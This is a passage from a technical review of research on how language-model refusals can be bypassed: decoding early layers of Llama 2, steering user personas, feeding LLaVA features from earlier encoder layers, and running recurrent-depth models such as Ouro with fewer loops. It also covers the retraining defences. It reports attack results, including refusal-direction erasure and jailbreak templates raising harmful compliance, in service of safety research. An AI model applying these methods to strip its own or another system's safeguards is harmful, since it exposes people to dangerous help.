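To decode from layer $\ell$, a researcher applies the readout matrix $W$ to the state after that layer instead of to the final state $x^{L}$. If $c^{k}$ is what layer $k$ adds to the state, and we again ignore rescaling, the scores become

$$W x^{\ell} = W\Big(x^{L} - \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} c^{k}\Big)$$

Decoding from an earlier layer leaves out everything the later layers would have added. If the early layers prepare an answer and the late layers replace it with a refusal, decoding before the late layers should recover the answer.

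Ordinary training fits the readout to final states only, so an earlier state may contain the right information in a form that the readout turns into the wrong word. When *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) produced every token of a 24-layer model's text from layer 12, perplexity rose from 1.70 to 178, and the text stayed coherent for a median of about eight tokens. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) found that very early layers produced extremely poor text and were often overconfident in wrong answers, so it let its 32-layer models stop no earlier than layer 16.

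### Taking only the first token from an earlier layer

In *Who's asking?* (2024), Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues avoided most of this damage by decoding only the first token of the reply from an earlier layer. They then generated the rest using all 40 layers of the model, Llama 2 13B chat, with that first token included in the input.

The researchers started with AdvBench, a collection of about 500 bluntly worded harmful requests. The model refused these, so the researchers had another language model reword them to sound less harmful, and kept 100 for testing. The unmodified model responded to 39 percent of them. The rewording had made about ten of the 100 harmless, and the model answered those too.

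A language model judged whether each reply began to answer or showed willingness to answer, so the response rate measures willingness rather than harmful compliance. Human raters agreed only moderately on the same question, with a score of 0.415 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The score fell to 0.378 when the researchers included the language model as a rater.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried every second layer from 5 to 39. Layer 25 was the most effective, with a response rate of 40 percent, one percentage point above the unmodified model. The rate reached 55 or 56 percent (the paper gives both figures) only when they counted a request as answered if any layer above 13 produced an answer. They conclude that the safeguards are spread over the layers, and that different layers guard against different requests.

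But this way of counting gives the modified model 13 attempts at each request and the unmodified model one. Thirteen different first tokens might produce a few extra answers whichever layers they came from. A fairer control would start the unmodified model's reply with each of its 13 most likely first tokens and count the same way.

### The effect of user personas

The other half of the study nearly provides such a control. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested whether refusal depends on the user persona, the attributes the model infers about the person asking. They changed the persona either by placing about 100 identity statements before the request or by steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state or subtracts one from it. They computed each vector from paired answers to yes-or-no questions about a trait. A preference for coffee over tea was the neutral comparison.

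The table gives response rates under steering. Without a steering vector, the rate was 39 percent in normal use and 55 or 56 percent when an answer from any layer above 13 counted as a response.

| Vector | Added, normal decoding | Subtracted, normal decoding | Added, any layer counts | Subtracted, any layer counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 23% | 53% | 65% | 79% |
| Unlawful | 32% | 48% | 73% | 78% |
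| Altruistic | 38% | 38% | 74% | 64% |
| Refusal | 32% | 42% | 60% | 77% |
| Prefers coffee to tea | 45% | 40% | 70% | 77% |

In normal decoding, the selfish vector had a clear effect, with a 30-point difference between adding and subtracting it, but the altruistic vector did not. With only 100 requests, the sampling error is about five points, so the small rises from the coffee and refusal vectors could be due to chance.

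The last two columns are hard to reconcile with layer-specific safeguards. Subtracting the coffee vector raised the any-layer rate to 77 percent, almost as high as subtracting the selfish vector did, though a preference for coffee has no obvious connection with safety. Adding the selfish vector made the model refuse more in normal use but also raised the any-layer rate, to 65 percent. More likely, almost any disturbance changes the first words that the layers produce, and at least one of the 13 attempts often begins an answer.

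Written statements had different effects from steering. The response rate stayed at 38 percent when the user claimed to be altruistic, but fell to 27 percent when the user claimed to be selfish and to 13 percent when the user claimed to be unlawful. Only the curious persona raised it noticeably, to 46 percent. The statements also tended to make the model refuse harmless requests, which steering mostly did not, although the set of harmless requests was very small.

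To find out why the selfish vector mattered, the researchers inserted the steered states into a new prompt that asked the model to explain the user's motives. When they subtracted the vector, the model described more innocent motives. For instance, it explained a request for misinformation as an exercise in critical thinking. This suggests that the persona affects whether the model recognizes harm as well as whether it refuses. But the inserted states still contained the effect of steering, so the model may partly have been describing the vector itself.

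The selfish vector also had a cosine of 0.88 with the refusal vector, so the two point in similar directions. Ghandeharioun and colleagues present persona steering as more effective than steering refusal directly. But they built their refusal vector from yes-or-no questions about willingness to respond, whereas Arditi and colleagues compared the states that harmful and harmless requests produce. The weak result for refusal steering may be due more to how they built the vector than to refusal itself.

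A follow-up on Gemma 7B tested steering but not early decoding, and it also counted success at any layer. Adding the coffee vector produced a response rate of 78 percent and subtracting it produced 58 percent, a larger gap than the altruistic vector's 81 and 64 percent. The persona effect is therefore less certain in that model.

### How much the first token decides

An earlier experiment in the same paper decoded the first token from layers 1 to 5 of Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 13B, a model trained on conversations shared by users. Human raters found more harmful replies than in normal use, especially from Vicuna, and more uninformative ones. But the researchers had kept only requests that the models originally refused with replies most raters judged safe, so any disturbance could only raise the count of harmful replies.

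A state from the first five layers is also unlikely to contain a prepared answer. Of two sample replies in the raters' instructions, one opens with the meaningless fragment "tery" and then gives harmful help, and the other opens with "publicly" and then refuses. If these are typical, a simpler explanation is that the early layer supplied only a stray opening word or fragment and the complete network wrote the rest.

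On this explanation, the experiments mainly show how much the rest of a reply depends on its opening. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) shows the same dependence in an Olmo base model, which has had no assistant training. Two openings that differed only in punctuation and spacing gave harmful-response rates of 0.2 and 42.4 percent. But the first token does not fully determine whether a reply is harmful. *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (2026) found that only 48 percent of replies were genuinely harmful after the model's first-token preference had switched from refusal to compliance.

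### Image features from an earlier layer

A vision-language model has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small projection network converts those vectors into a form the language model can use, and the language model processes them together with the user's text. In LLaVA-1.5 (2023), the encoder has 24 layers and the language model is the 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna. The projection network normally receives the output of the encoder's second-to-last layer.

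Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Alignment*, first posted in November 2024, took the output of an earlier encoder layer instead. If $E^{\ell}$ is the encoder up to layer $\ell$, $P$ the projection network and $\pi$ the language model, the reply changes from

$$y = \pi\big(P(E^{L}(\text{image})),\ \text{text}\big) \quad\text{to}\quad \hat{y} = \pi\big(P(E^{\ell}(\text{image})),\ \text{text}\big)$$

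where $L$ is the usual layer. The text, the projection network and every layer of the language model stay the same. The requests were harmful, but the pictures were ordinary ones, such as a city skyline or a television, and had no necessary connection with the text.

Bachu and colleagues suggest that safety training covers only a limited range of internal states. The language model learns to refuse harmful text when it comes with features from the usual encoder layer. Features from another layer have the right shape but different values, and the projection network has not learned to convert them. Attention then mixes these features with the text, so the language model enters a combined state that safety training did not cover. It may still write fluently, because pretraining exposed it to a much wider range of text than safety training did. Bachu and colleagues did not test this interpretation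 by measuring a refusal signal inside the language model.

The next table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5. The custom set paired 10 harmful requests with 10 pictures, and the AdvBench set paired harmful requests from the AdvBench collection with everyday photographs. Llama Guard is a classifier that labels replies safe or unsafe.

| Measure | Encoder layers 1–8 | Layers 9–16 | Layers 17–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
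| Harmful replies, custom set, Llama Guard | 75.4% | 70.0% | 48.5% |
| Harmful replies, custom set, human raters | 29.5% | 55.1% | 66.0% |
| Harmful replies, AdvBench set, Llama Guard | 83.3% | 53.5% | 51.2% |
| Harmful replies, AdvBench set, human raters | 39.7% | 83.3% | 64.4% |
| Correct answers to ordinary questions about images | 24.8% | 47.3% | 74.1% |

Llama Guard rated replies generated from the earliest layers' features as the most dangerous, while the human raters judged them the least dangerous. The three volunteers' ratings deserve more weight because they agreed closely and did not know which setting had produced each reply, although each volunteer rated only 200 replies spread over many settings. Bachu and colleagues report that exits from early layers sometimes produced incomplete or incoherent text, and that Llama Guard once marked a single Cyrillic letter as unsafe, so much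 of the apparent danger in the first column probably comes from broken output. The Perspective toxicity score, another automatic measure, can penalize a refusal for repeating the words of the request. It gave one such refusal a score of 42, against 1.7 for a bare apology.

The intervention also damages the model's use of pictures, with accuracy on ordinary image questions falling by two-thirds between the last group of layers and the first. The harmful requests did not depend on the picture, so a model that lost this ability could still answer them coherently, and many of the published examples are coherent. But there is no matching test of how well the model answers harmless questions that don't depend on the picture.

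The averages also can't be compared cleanly with normal use, because the group of layers 17 to 24 includes the layer that LLaVA-1.5 normally uses. In individual examples, the model refused requests when given the usual features but answered them when given features from earlier layers. In plots for LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 Vision, harmfulness varies irregularly from layer to layer.

Bachu and colleagues describe harmful information as unevenly distributed across the encoder's layers. But when the picture is harmless, the encoder receives no harmful information. The harmful content is in the text, and the knowledge needed to answer it is in the language model. A useful control would feed the language model random features of a similar size, or scrambled features from a different picture. If those weakened refusal equally, the effect would be due mostly to unusual input rather than to the encoder's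 layers.

### Training on the earlier features

If refusal fails because safety training never included these states, adding them to the training should help. Bachu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to LLaVA-1.5 while it received features from a chosen encoder layer. They kept the encoder and projection network fixed and trained a small set of added weights in the language model. For request $x$ and reply $y$, the training maximised

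$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{original}}\big)$$

Here $r$ is the score from a reward model trained on human preferences. The second term penalises the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, and $\eta$ sets the size of the penalty.

| Average over the encoder's layers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, custom set, Llama Guard | 64.6% | 38.0% |
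| Harmful replies, custom set, human raters | 50.2% | 16.7% |
| Harmful replies, AdvBench set, Llama Guard | 62.7% | 42.4% |
| Harmful replies, held-out requests from the training collection, Llama Guard | 50.6% | 10.5% |
| Correct answers to ordinary questions about images | 48.7% | 48.2% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 4.7% | 4.0% |

The model became safer without refusing more of the harmless requests in XSTest, some of which sound dangerous. The gain was largest on requests from the collection used in training, so some of it was specific to that kind of request. Supervised fine-tuning on the same collection helped much less, lowering the custom-set average only from 64.6 to 55.1 percent.

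In some examples, the retrained model's safer reply was only that it was not sure what the user was asking. In others, it still gave the harmful answer. The method is also laborious because it trains on each encoder layer separately. Bachu and colleagues leave training on all layers at once to future work and warn that it might weaken the protection at individual layers or reduce general ability. Their theoretical argument, adapted from earlier work on reinforcement learning, covers only improvement in reward for the layer being trained, and a reward model that misjudges harm could reward a harmful reply.

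### A late safeguard or an unfamiliar state

The two experiments intervene at opposite ends of the computation. Early decoding leaves out the later layers' contribution to the first token, so it could in principle bypass a safeguard in those layers. The image experiment runs the complete language model, so any safeguard in the later layers still runs. If the model fails to refuse, the cause must be either the state that reaches the safeguard or how the model responds to that state.

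If refusals depend on a single late safeguard, decoding from a layer just below it should produce answers to many of the requests that the full model refuses. In Llama 2, the best layer added one percentage point. This is evidence against a single late safeguard but does not rule one out, because the readout may be unable to use states from earlier layers, which are unfamiliar to it.

Later work on other models suggests that refusal becomes readable late but begins earlier. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) applied the readout at each layer and compared the scores of words that begin refusals with those of words that begin compliant replies. The refusal score strengthened through the late layers and overtook the compliance score near the output. The paper also swapped internal states between versions of the model and found that the final-layer state controlled whether it refused. This result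 is almost guaranteed, because the readout computes the first token from that state alone, and it doesn't show which layers produced the refusal.

Information about harm is available before the final layer. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) detected harmful behaviour by AI agents in Qwen3-4B slightly better with a probe at layer 22 of 36 (80.9) than with one at the final layer (79.0). *Localizing Safety Alignment* finds the weights responsible for refusal mainly in the middle of the network. The position of safety-related layers may also vary between models. *DSCD* (2025), which reads predictions from many layers to reduce toxic output, places the layers most associated with safety near the input in two models and deeper in a third. On balance, the late layers seem to put a decision already under way into words more than they hide a finished harmful answer.

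The image results fit the idea of an unfamiliar state better. The success of retraining also supports it, though not decisively, because extra safety training might have helped whatever the cause. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) examined 10 vision-language models and found small groups of neurons that support refusal of harmful text, but no comparable groups for harmful images. If LLaVA-1.5 works similarly, unusual image features probably interfere with a mechanism that responds mainly to the text. *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) likewise attributes refusal failures to images arranged differently from those in safety training, even though the models can still recognise their content.

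Both experiments can be explained without assuming hidden knowledge. Pretraining gives a model the ability to answer many harmful requests, and safety training makes the model less likely to answer them but does not necessarily remove the ability. A harmful answer after an intervention shows that the ability is still in the weights, not that the answer was already present in the intermediate state.

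Both results come from models released in 2023 (Llama 2, Vicuna and LLaVA-1.5), and neither seems to have been directly replicated on a newer one. Newer vision-language models may also start from a safer baseline. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) found that most of the models they tested rarely complied when a plainly harmful request came with an unrelated harmless image. They used the usual image features, so their result doesn't show how those models would respond to features from an earlier layer. Replicating early decoding would also require a readout that can interpret intermediate states, which is one reason to study models designed to stop after different numbers of loops.

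## Running fewer loops in recurrent-depth models

Whoever runs a recurrent-depth model can choose how many times it loops through its block of weights. Fewer loops use less compute, so a provider has a reason to cut them. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of cutting loops on four Ouro models and Huginn-0125. With fewer loops, the models gave more help with harmful requests, even though their internal states still contained information about harm.

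### How the loops work

If $h_k$ is the internal state after $k$ loops, $x$ is the input and $f$ is the repeated block, then

$$h_{k+1} = f(h_k, x), \qquad k = 0, \dots, r-1$$

After $r$ loops, the readout turns $h_r$ into scores for the next token. Since $f$ is the same in every loop, a run with two loops uses the same weights as a run with four, but the readout uses $h_2$ instead of $h_4$. In an ordinary model, each layer has its own weights, so skipping half the layers leaves those weights out entirely.

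Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, built Ouro in two sizes, with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters. Each size has a base version and a "Thinking" version with extra training in written reasoning. The smaller model has 24 layers and normally runs them four times, so each token goes through 96 layer steps. During pretraining, Ouro predicted the next token after every loop, and the training minimised

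$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{4} p_t\,\ell^{(t)} - \beta H(p)$$

Here $\ell^{(t)}$ is the prediction error after loop $t$, and $p_t$ is the weight that the exit gate, a small added network, gives to that loop. The last term rewards the gate for spreading its weight over several loops. This training makes Ouro much better suited to early decoding than the ordinary models in the previous section.

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Huginn-0125, a model with 3.5 billion parameters. Only its middle block repeats, on average 32 times during training.

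Zhu and colleagues had already found that Ouro's replies to harmful requests became less harmful as the number of loops rose. They gave it 330 such requests and had another language model score the replies. The trend continued from five to eight loops, beyond the range used in training, by which point scores on ordinary benchmarks had begun to fall. Azizi and colleagues overlook this result when they say that no earlier work measured safety against loop count. Their study adds a measure of refusals of harmless requests, a check for broken text and interventions on the internal state.

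### Telling lost refusal from broken text

The test set contained 260 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from three public collections. One of these, JailbreakBench, pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. The researchers labelled each reply with Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, and also searched for common refusal openings.

At low loop counts, some replies were on topic but useless. When asked how to get around plagiarism detection, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking at one loop wrote a few muddled sentences and then printed the same four characters more than 180 times. The classifier counted this as harmful compliance. To exclude such replies, the researchers discarded any in which more than 25 percent of the three-word sequences had already appeared, or in which more than 2 percent of neighbouring word pairs repeated the same word. Nonsense without this repetition can still pass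 the filter.

They measured refusal in four ways:

- Plain generation let the model write up to a fixed number of tokens.
- The forced-answer method cut off the model's written reasoning after a set length and scored only the answer that followed.
- The equal-length method cut all replies to a prompt to the length of the shortest one, so that longer replies could not look more harmful simply because they contained more text.
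- The fourth method generated no text. It compared the probability that the model gave to a sentence that begins to comply with the probability of a fixed refusal.

The three text-based methods gave refusal gaps within 0.035 of one another at two or more loops. At one loop, where broken text was most common, the gaps differed by up to 0.156.

### What happened to refusal

The next table shows the results for plain generation after filtering. All figures are proportions. The last column is accuracy on 120 problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics test.

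| Model | Loops | Refuses harmful | Refuses harmless | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 1 | 0.664 | 0.400 | 0.264 | 0.270 | 0.433 |
| | 2 | 0.716 | 0.151 | 0.565 | 0.236 | 0.700 |
| | 4 | 0.887 | 0.150 | 0.737 | 0.079 | 0.783 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 1 | 0.306 | 0.173 | 0.133 | 0.622 | 0.308 |
| | 2 | 0.705 | 0.062 | 0.644 | 0.205 | 0.692 |
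| | 4 | 0.873 | 0.046 | 0.827 | 0.038 | 0.775 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 1 | 0.596 | 0.133 | 0.463 | 0.344 | 0.517 |
| | 2 | 0.862 | 0.061 | 0.801 | 0.054 | 0.783 |
| | 4 | 0.885 | 0.050 | 0.834 | 0.035 | 0.800 |

At full depth, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking refused 87.3% of the harmful requests and 4.6% of the harmless ones, a refusal gap of 82.7 percentage points. With one loop, it refused 30.6% of the harmful requests and 17.3% of the harmless ones, which reduced the gap to 13.3 points. Its refusals therefore depended much less on whether a request was harmful.

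The one-loop figures for this model are uncertain because only 98 harmful and 75 harmless prompts had usable replies after filtering, and because a larger version of the classifier put harmful compliance at 0.469 instead of 0.622. The two-loop result is more reliable, since 99 percent of the replies to harmful prompts passed the filter. At two loops, the model solved 83 of the 120 maths problems, compared with 93 at full depth, while harmful compliance rose about fivefold, from 0.038 to 0.205. A provider who checked only the maths score would miss that rise.

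Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, however, refused almost as often at two loops as at its usual number. Its harmful compliance rose clearly only at one loop, where it reached 0.344 and 96 percent of the replies to harmful prompts were still coherent. In one example at one loop, the model was asked to explain how to commit insider trading. Its written reasoning still described insider trading as illegal, but its reply outlined the process in general terms, surrounded by warnings.

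The method that generated no text supports the finding in the two smaller models. At full depth, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking gave the complying sentence the higher probability on 40.5% of harmful prompts, and at one loop it did so on 77.0%. On harmless prompts, the share barely changed, from 76.0% to 78.0%. The log-probabilities also shifted towards compliance by 0.303 more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones (95% confidence interval 0.214 to 0.391).

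For Ouro-1.4B, the same calculation gave 0.246, with an interval from 0.160 to 0.332. But the share of harmful prompts on which this model preferred to comply did not rise (0.895 at full depth and 0.870 at one loop). For Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the method found no effect (−0.020, with an interval from −0.065 to 0.026), so the only evidence for that model comes from its generated text.

### Whether refusal falls faster than ability

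To test for harm recognition, Azizi and colleagues fitted a probe to the internal state after each loop, using 150 harmful and 150 harmless prompts. They scored it by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. For Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the probe scored 0.967 after one loop and 0.986 at full depth. The corresponding scores were 0.960 and 0.982 for Ouro-1.4B, and 0.982 and 0.989 for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking.

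They then compared refusal with task ability by dividing each one-loop result by its full-depth value. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 0.133 / 0.827 = 0.161 of its refusal gap and 0.308 / 0.775 = 0.398 of its maths accuracy, a difference of −0.237. They estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on many resamples of the prompts.

| Model | Refusal gap kept minus maths accuracy kept | 95% interval |
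|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | −0.237 | −0.430 to −0.046 |
| Ouro-1.4B | −0.194 | −0.406 to +0.017 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | −0.090 | −0.250 to +0.072 |

Only the first interval excludes zero, so refusal fell faster than maths accuracy in one model and may have done so in the other two. Without the filter, the interval for Ouro-1.4B also excludes zero, but those figures include the broken replies.

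The comparison also depends on the task. GSM8K is easy for these models, and Zhu and colleagues had tested the Thinking versions on much harder problems at each loop count. The following table combines the two studies, and its last two rows use Zhu and colleagues' scores on OlympiadBench and AIME 2025, two sets of competition problems.

| Share of full-depth value kept | 1.4B-Thinking, 1 loop | 1.4B-Thinking, 2 loops | 2.6B-Thinking, 1 loop | 2.6B-Thinking, 2 loops |
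|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm probe, above chance | 96% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| School maths | 40% | 89% | 65% | 98% |
| Refusal gap | 16% | 78% | 56% | 96% |
| OlympiadBench | 3% | 83% | 25% | 90% |
| AIME 2025 | 1% | 54% | 4% | 81% |

The two studies generated text differently, so small differences between rows mean little, but at one loop both models lost far more of their ability at competition mathematics than of their refusal. Refusal seems to need several loops, more than school arithmetic but fewer than olympiad problems. The practical danger remains, because giving harmful help often takes less reasoning than solving an olympiad problem.

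### The refusal direction after one loop

Azizi and colleagues suggest that the later loops turn information about harm into a refusal. To test this, they computed a refusal direction after each loop by difference-in-means and compared it with the direction at full depth. In the two 1.4B models, the direction had not settled after one loop. Its cosine similarity with the full-depth direction was 0.412 in Ouro-1.4B and 0.486 in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, compared with 0.842 in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. After two loops, it was at least 0.801 in all three models.

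After one loop, the final direction alone could still separate harmful from harmless prompts, with an AUC of 0.880 in Ouro-1.4B, 0.887 in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and 0.966 in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. A fresh probe found a stronger signal, but most of that signal was present along the final direction.

Erasing the direction at full depth had very different effects on the three models:

| Model | Refuses harmful before erasure | Refuses harmful after erasure |
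|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.950 | 0.130 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 0.980 | 0.750 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 0.950 | 0.890 |

Removing the direction from Ouro-1.4B raised harmful compliance from 0.050 to 0.850 and reduced the refusal gap from 0.800 to 0.080. This is strong evidence that the base model needs the direction to refuse. The two Thinking models mostly kept refusing without it. They may use other directions, or their written reasoning may preserve the decision to refuse, as Yang and colleagues found in a different reasoning model.

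Ouro-1.4B-Thinking lost the largest share of its refusal gap when it ran one loop, yet erasure affected it much less than it affected Ouro-1.4B. This doesn't fit Azizi and colleagues' claim that erasure has a larger effect on more fragile models. Ranking the models by cosine correctly identifies Ouro-2.6B-Thinking as the one that keeps the most refusal, but puts the two smaller models in the wrong order.

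The researchers also tried adding the full-depth direction to the state at one loop. This fixed vector pushes every request equally far towards refusal, so it can separate harmful from harmless requests only if the harmful ones were already closer to the point where the model refuses.

| Model at one loop | Refusal gap before | Refusal gap after adding the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | −0.100 | −0.050 |
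| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | −0.170 | +0.220 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | +0.350 | +0.370 |

Only Ouro-1.4B-Thinking became clearly more selective, although all three models refused more harmful and harmless requests. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's refusal rate rose from 0.320 to 0.910 on harmful requests and from 0.490 to 0.690 on harmless ones, so the gap between them went from −0.170 to +0.220. A random vector of the same length moved the gap to −0.050, so part of the improvement may have come simply from disturbing the state. The starting gaps differ from those in the main results, where Ouro-1.4B-Thinking had a gap of +0.133 at one loop, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

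A missing refusal direction is therefore a reasonable partial explanation for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's behavior. It explains less about the other models, because restoring the direction did not make them refuse selectively again.

### Removing layers from ordinary models

Any model gets worse with less computation, so Azizi and colleagues removed layers from two dense models of similar size. When Qwen3-1.7B ran only 7 of its 28 layers, it produced strings of meaningless syllables. Because the syllables rarely repeated, 82 percent of the replies to harmful prompts passed the filter. The classifier labelled the text as refusal at a rate of 0.953 for harmful prompts and 0.994 for harmless ones, but these figures show only that the model had stopped working.

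Removing one or two layers gives a more useful comparison.

| Model | Layers removed | School maths kept | Refusal gap kept | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 of 28 | 0.864 | 0.975 | +0.111 | −0.074 to +0.286 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 of 28 | 0.625 | 0.894 | +0.269 | +0.075 to +0.468 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 1 of 28 | 0.513 | 0.809 | +0.297 | +0.062 to +0.568 |

In both models, refusal lasted longer than mathematical ability, the reverse of the order in Ouro. Harmful compliance also stayed close to normal. The evidence is limited because only 35 percent of Qwen3-1.7B's replies to harmful prompts passed the filter after two layers were removed. Its harmful compliance reached 0.270 with four layers removed, but that figure comes from 37 replies by a model that could solve only 6 percent of the maths problems.

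The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looping, because the two kinds of model were trained differently. Ouro was trained to predict text after every loop, so running it with two loops is normal for it. The Qwen models had never run with missing layers. A fairer control would be a dense model trained to work at several depths. If that model also stopped refusing before it lost its ability to do mathematics, the cause would be flexible depth rather than the reuse of weights.

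The dense control also weakens the evidence for harm recognition. With only half its layers run, Qwen3-1.7B solved less than 1 percent of the maths problems and refused nearly every prompt, harmful or not, yet a probe on it still scored 0.975. High probe accuracy after one loop in Ouro therefore does not show that the shortened model can use the information about harm.

### Results from a second group

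These looped models are all small, from 1.4 to 3.5 billion parameters, and most of the evidence comes from one research group. In *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) partially check it on the two base versions of Ouro. They measured the share of replies that a classifier judged harmful, both for direct requests from four collections and for adversarial versions of such requests.

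| Harmful replies | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, direct requests | 0.259 | 0.393 | 0.269 | 0.244 |
| Ouro-1.4B, adversarial prompts | 0.299 | 0.489 | 0.618 | 0.611 |
| Ouro-2.6B, direct requests | 0.411 | 0.217 | 0.296 | 0.283 |
| Ouro-2.6B, adversarial prompts | 0.481 | 0.702 | 0.729 | 0.715 |

On direct requests, Ouro-2.6B was most harmful at one loop, which agrees with Azizi and colleagues' results. Ouro-1.4B was about as harmful at one loop as at four, but Azizi and colleagues found that its harmful compliance fell from 0.350 at one loop to 0.115 at four, even before filtering. Broken text is therefore not enough to explain the disagreement. The two studies used different requests and classifiers, and either difference could contribute.

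With adversarial prompts, both models became more harmful as they ran more loops. Running more loops may make a model better at following a complicated prompt and at writing an answer the classifier recognises as help. Wang and colleagues measured general ability only at four loops, so the low rates of harmful answers at one loop could be due to weaker general ability as much as to safer behaviour.

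Azizi and colleagues obtained the opposite result with three standard jailbreak templates. In Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the most effective template raised harmful compliance from 0.080 to 0.717 at full depth, and to 0.830 at one loop. Their templates were fixed, whereas Wang and colleagues optimised prompts against particular loop counts, and the two groups tested different versions of Ouro. So fewer loops are not always less safe, but both studies suggest that a safety score at one depth does not reliably predict safety at another.

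### Two run-time repairs that failed

If harmful requests needed more computation, a model that chose its own depth might protect itself. Ouro's exit gate makes this possible. After loop $j$ it gives a probability $\lambda_j$ of stopping, and the run ends when the accumulated probability

$$1 - \prod_{j=1}^{n} (1 - \lambda_j)$$

reaches a threshold. If the first two probabilities are 0.2 and 0.5, the total after two loops is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 stops the run there.

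The gate used nearly the same number of loops for harmful and harmless requests. At the setting that used the fewest loops, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking averaged 2.44 on harmful prompts and 2.40 on harmless ones. The difference never exceeded 0.058 loops for any model or threshold. This is unsurprising, since Zhu and colleagues trained the gate on how much each extra loop improves next-token prediction, which isn't directly related to harm.

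Even so, the gate preserved refusal well in one model. When the gate used 46 percent of full computation, Ouro-1.4B had a refusal gap of 0.703, close to its full-depth gap of 0.712 on the same unfiltered measure. A fixed cut to the same average computation would have given an estimated 0.466. Azizi and colleagues report this advantage in an appendix but still describe the repair as a failure, and it did not help consistently. The gate's advantage was only 0.024 in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking at the setting that used the least computation, and the gate did slightly worse than a fixed cut in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking.

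The other possible fix was to choose a loop count for each request. A simulated best-case chooser had access to the model's responses at every depth and picked a depth where the model had behaved correctly. On Ouro-1.4B, this gave a refusal gap of 0.896 with an average of only 1.52 loops. But this chooser can pick from four responses to every prompt, so it has the same built-in advantage as the any-layer count in the early-decoding experiments.

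They also simulated a more limited chooser that knew whether each request was harmful and could set one depth for harmful requests and another for harmless ones. It did little better than a single fixed depth, and sometimes worse. The difference in refusal gap ranged from −0.060 to +0.111 on Ouro-1.4B. The right depth apparently varied between prompts in a way that harmfulness did not predict. A system that could reliably identify harmful requests could also refuse them without adjusting the loops.

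### Training at randomly chosen depths

Azizi and colleagues had more success when they changed the training. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights fixed. The data contained 1,200 harmful requests paired with refusals and 1,200 ordinary examples, half of them maths problems. They trained Ouro-1.4B in three ways. One corrected only the output of the final loop, another corrected the mixture of loops favoured by the exit gate, and a third corrected the output of one of the four loops, picked at random for each example.

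| Ouro-1.4B at one loop | Refuses harmful | Refuses harmless | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.664 | 0.400 | 0.264 | 0.270 | 0.433 |
| Final loop only | 0.983 | 0.865 | 0.118 | 0.009 | 0.317 |
| Exit-gate mixture | 0.991 | 0.926 | 0.066 | 0.009 | 0.317 |
| Random loop | 0.984 | 0.585 | 0.399 | 0.008 | 0.300 |

All three methods nearly eliminated harmful compliance at one loop. The first two did so mainly by making the model refuse almost everything. Random-loop training made its refusals more selective, but the model still refused 58.5% of harmless requests, which would be too many for most uses. At two loops, the model refused 27.5% of harmless requests after random-loop training, compared with 44.9% after final-loop training.

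Random-loop training kept its advantage at one loop when the researchers repeated both kinds of training with three random seeds. The refusal gap ranged from 0.371 to 0.520 after random-loop training and from 0.024 to 0.118 after final-loop training. At full depth, maths accuracy after random-loop training was 0.783 in the main run, the same as with no extra training, and averaged 0.750 over the three seeds. The test had only 120 problems, so a small loss would be hard to detect.

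Compared with final-loop training, random-loop training mainly helped the model answer more harmless requests. But under two jailbreak templates not included in training, the highest harmful compliance at any depth was higher after random-loop training (0.082 and 0.233) than after final-loop training (0.064 and 0.155).

Huginn gives a cleaner test of whether safety training at one depth extends to others, because the released model refused little and Azizi and colleagues added nearly all of its refusal behavior themselves.

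| Huginn-0125 | Refusal gap, final-loop training | Harmful compliance, final-loop training | Refusal gap, random-loop training | Harmful compliance, random-loop training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 loop | −0.194 | 0.194 | +0.003 | 0.008 |
| 4 loops | +0.453 | 0.194 | +0.379 | 0.040 |
| 8 loops | +0.523 | 0.040 | +0.458 | 0.027 |
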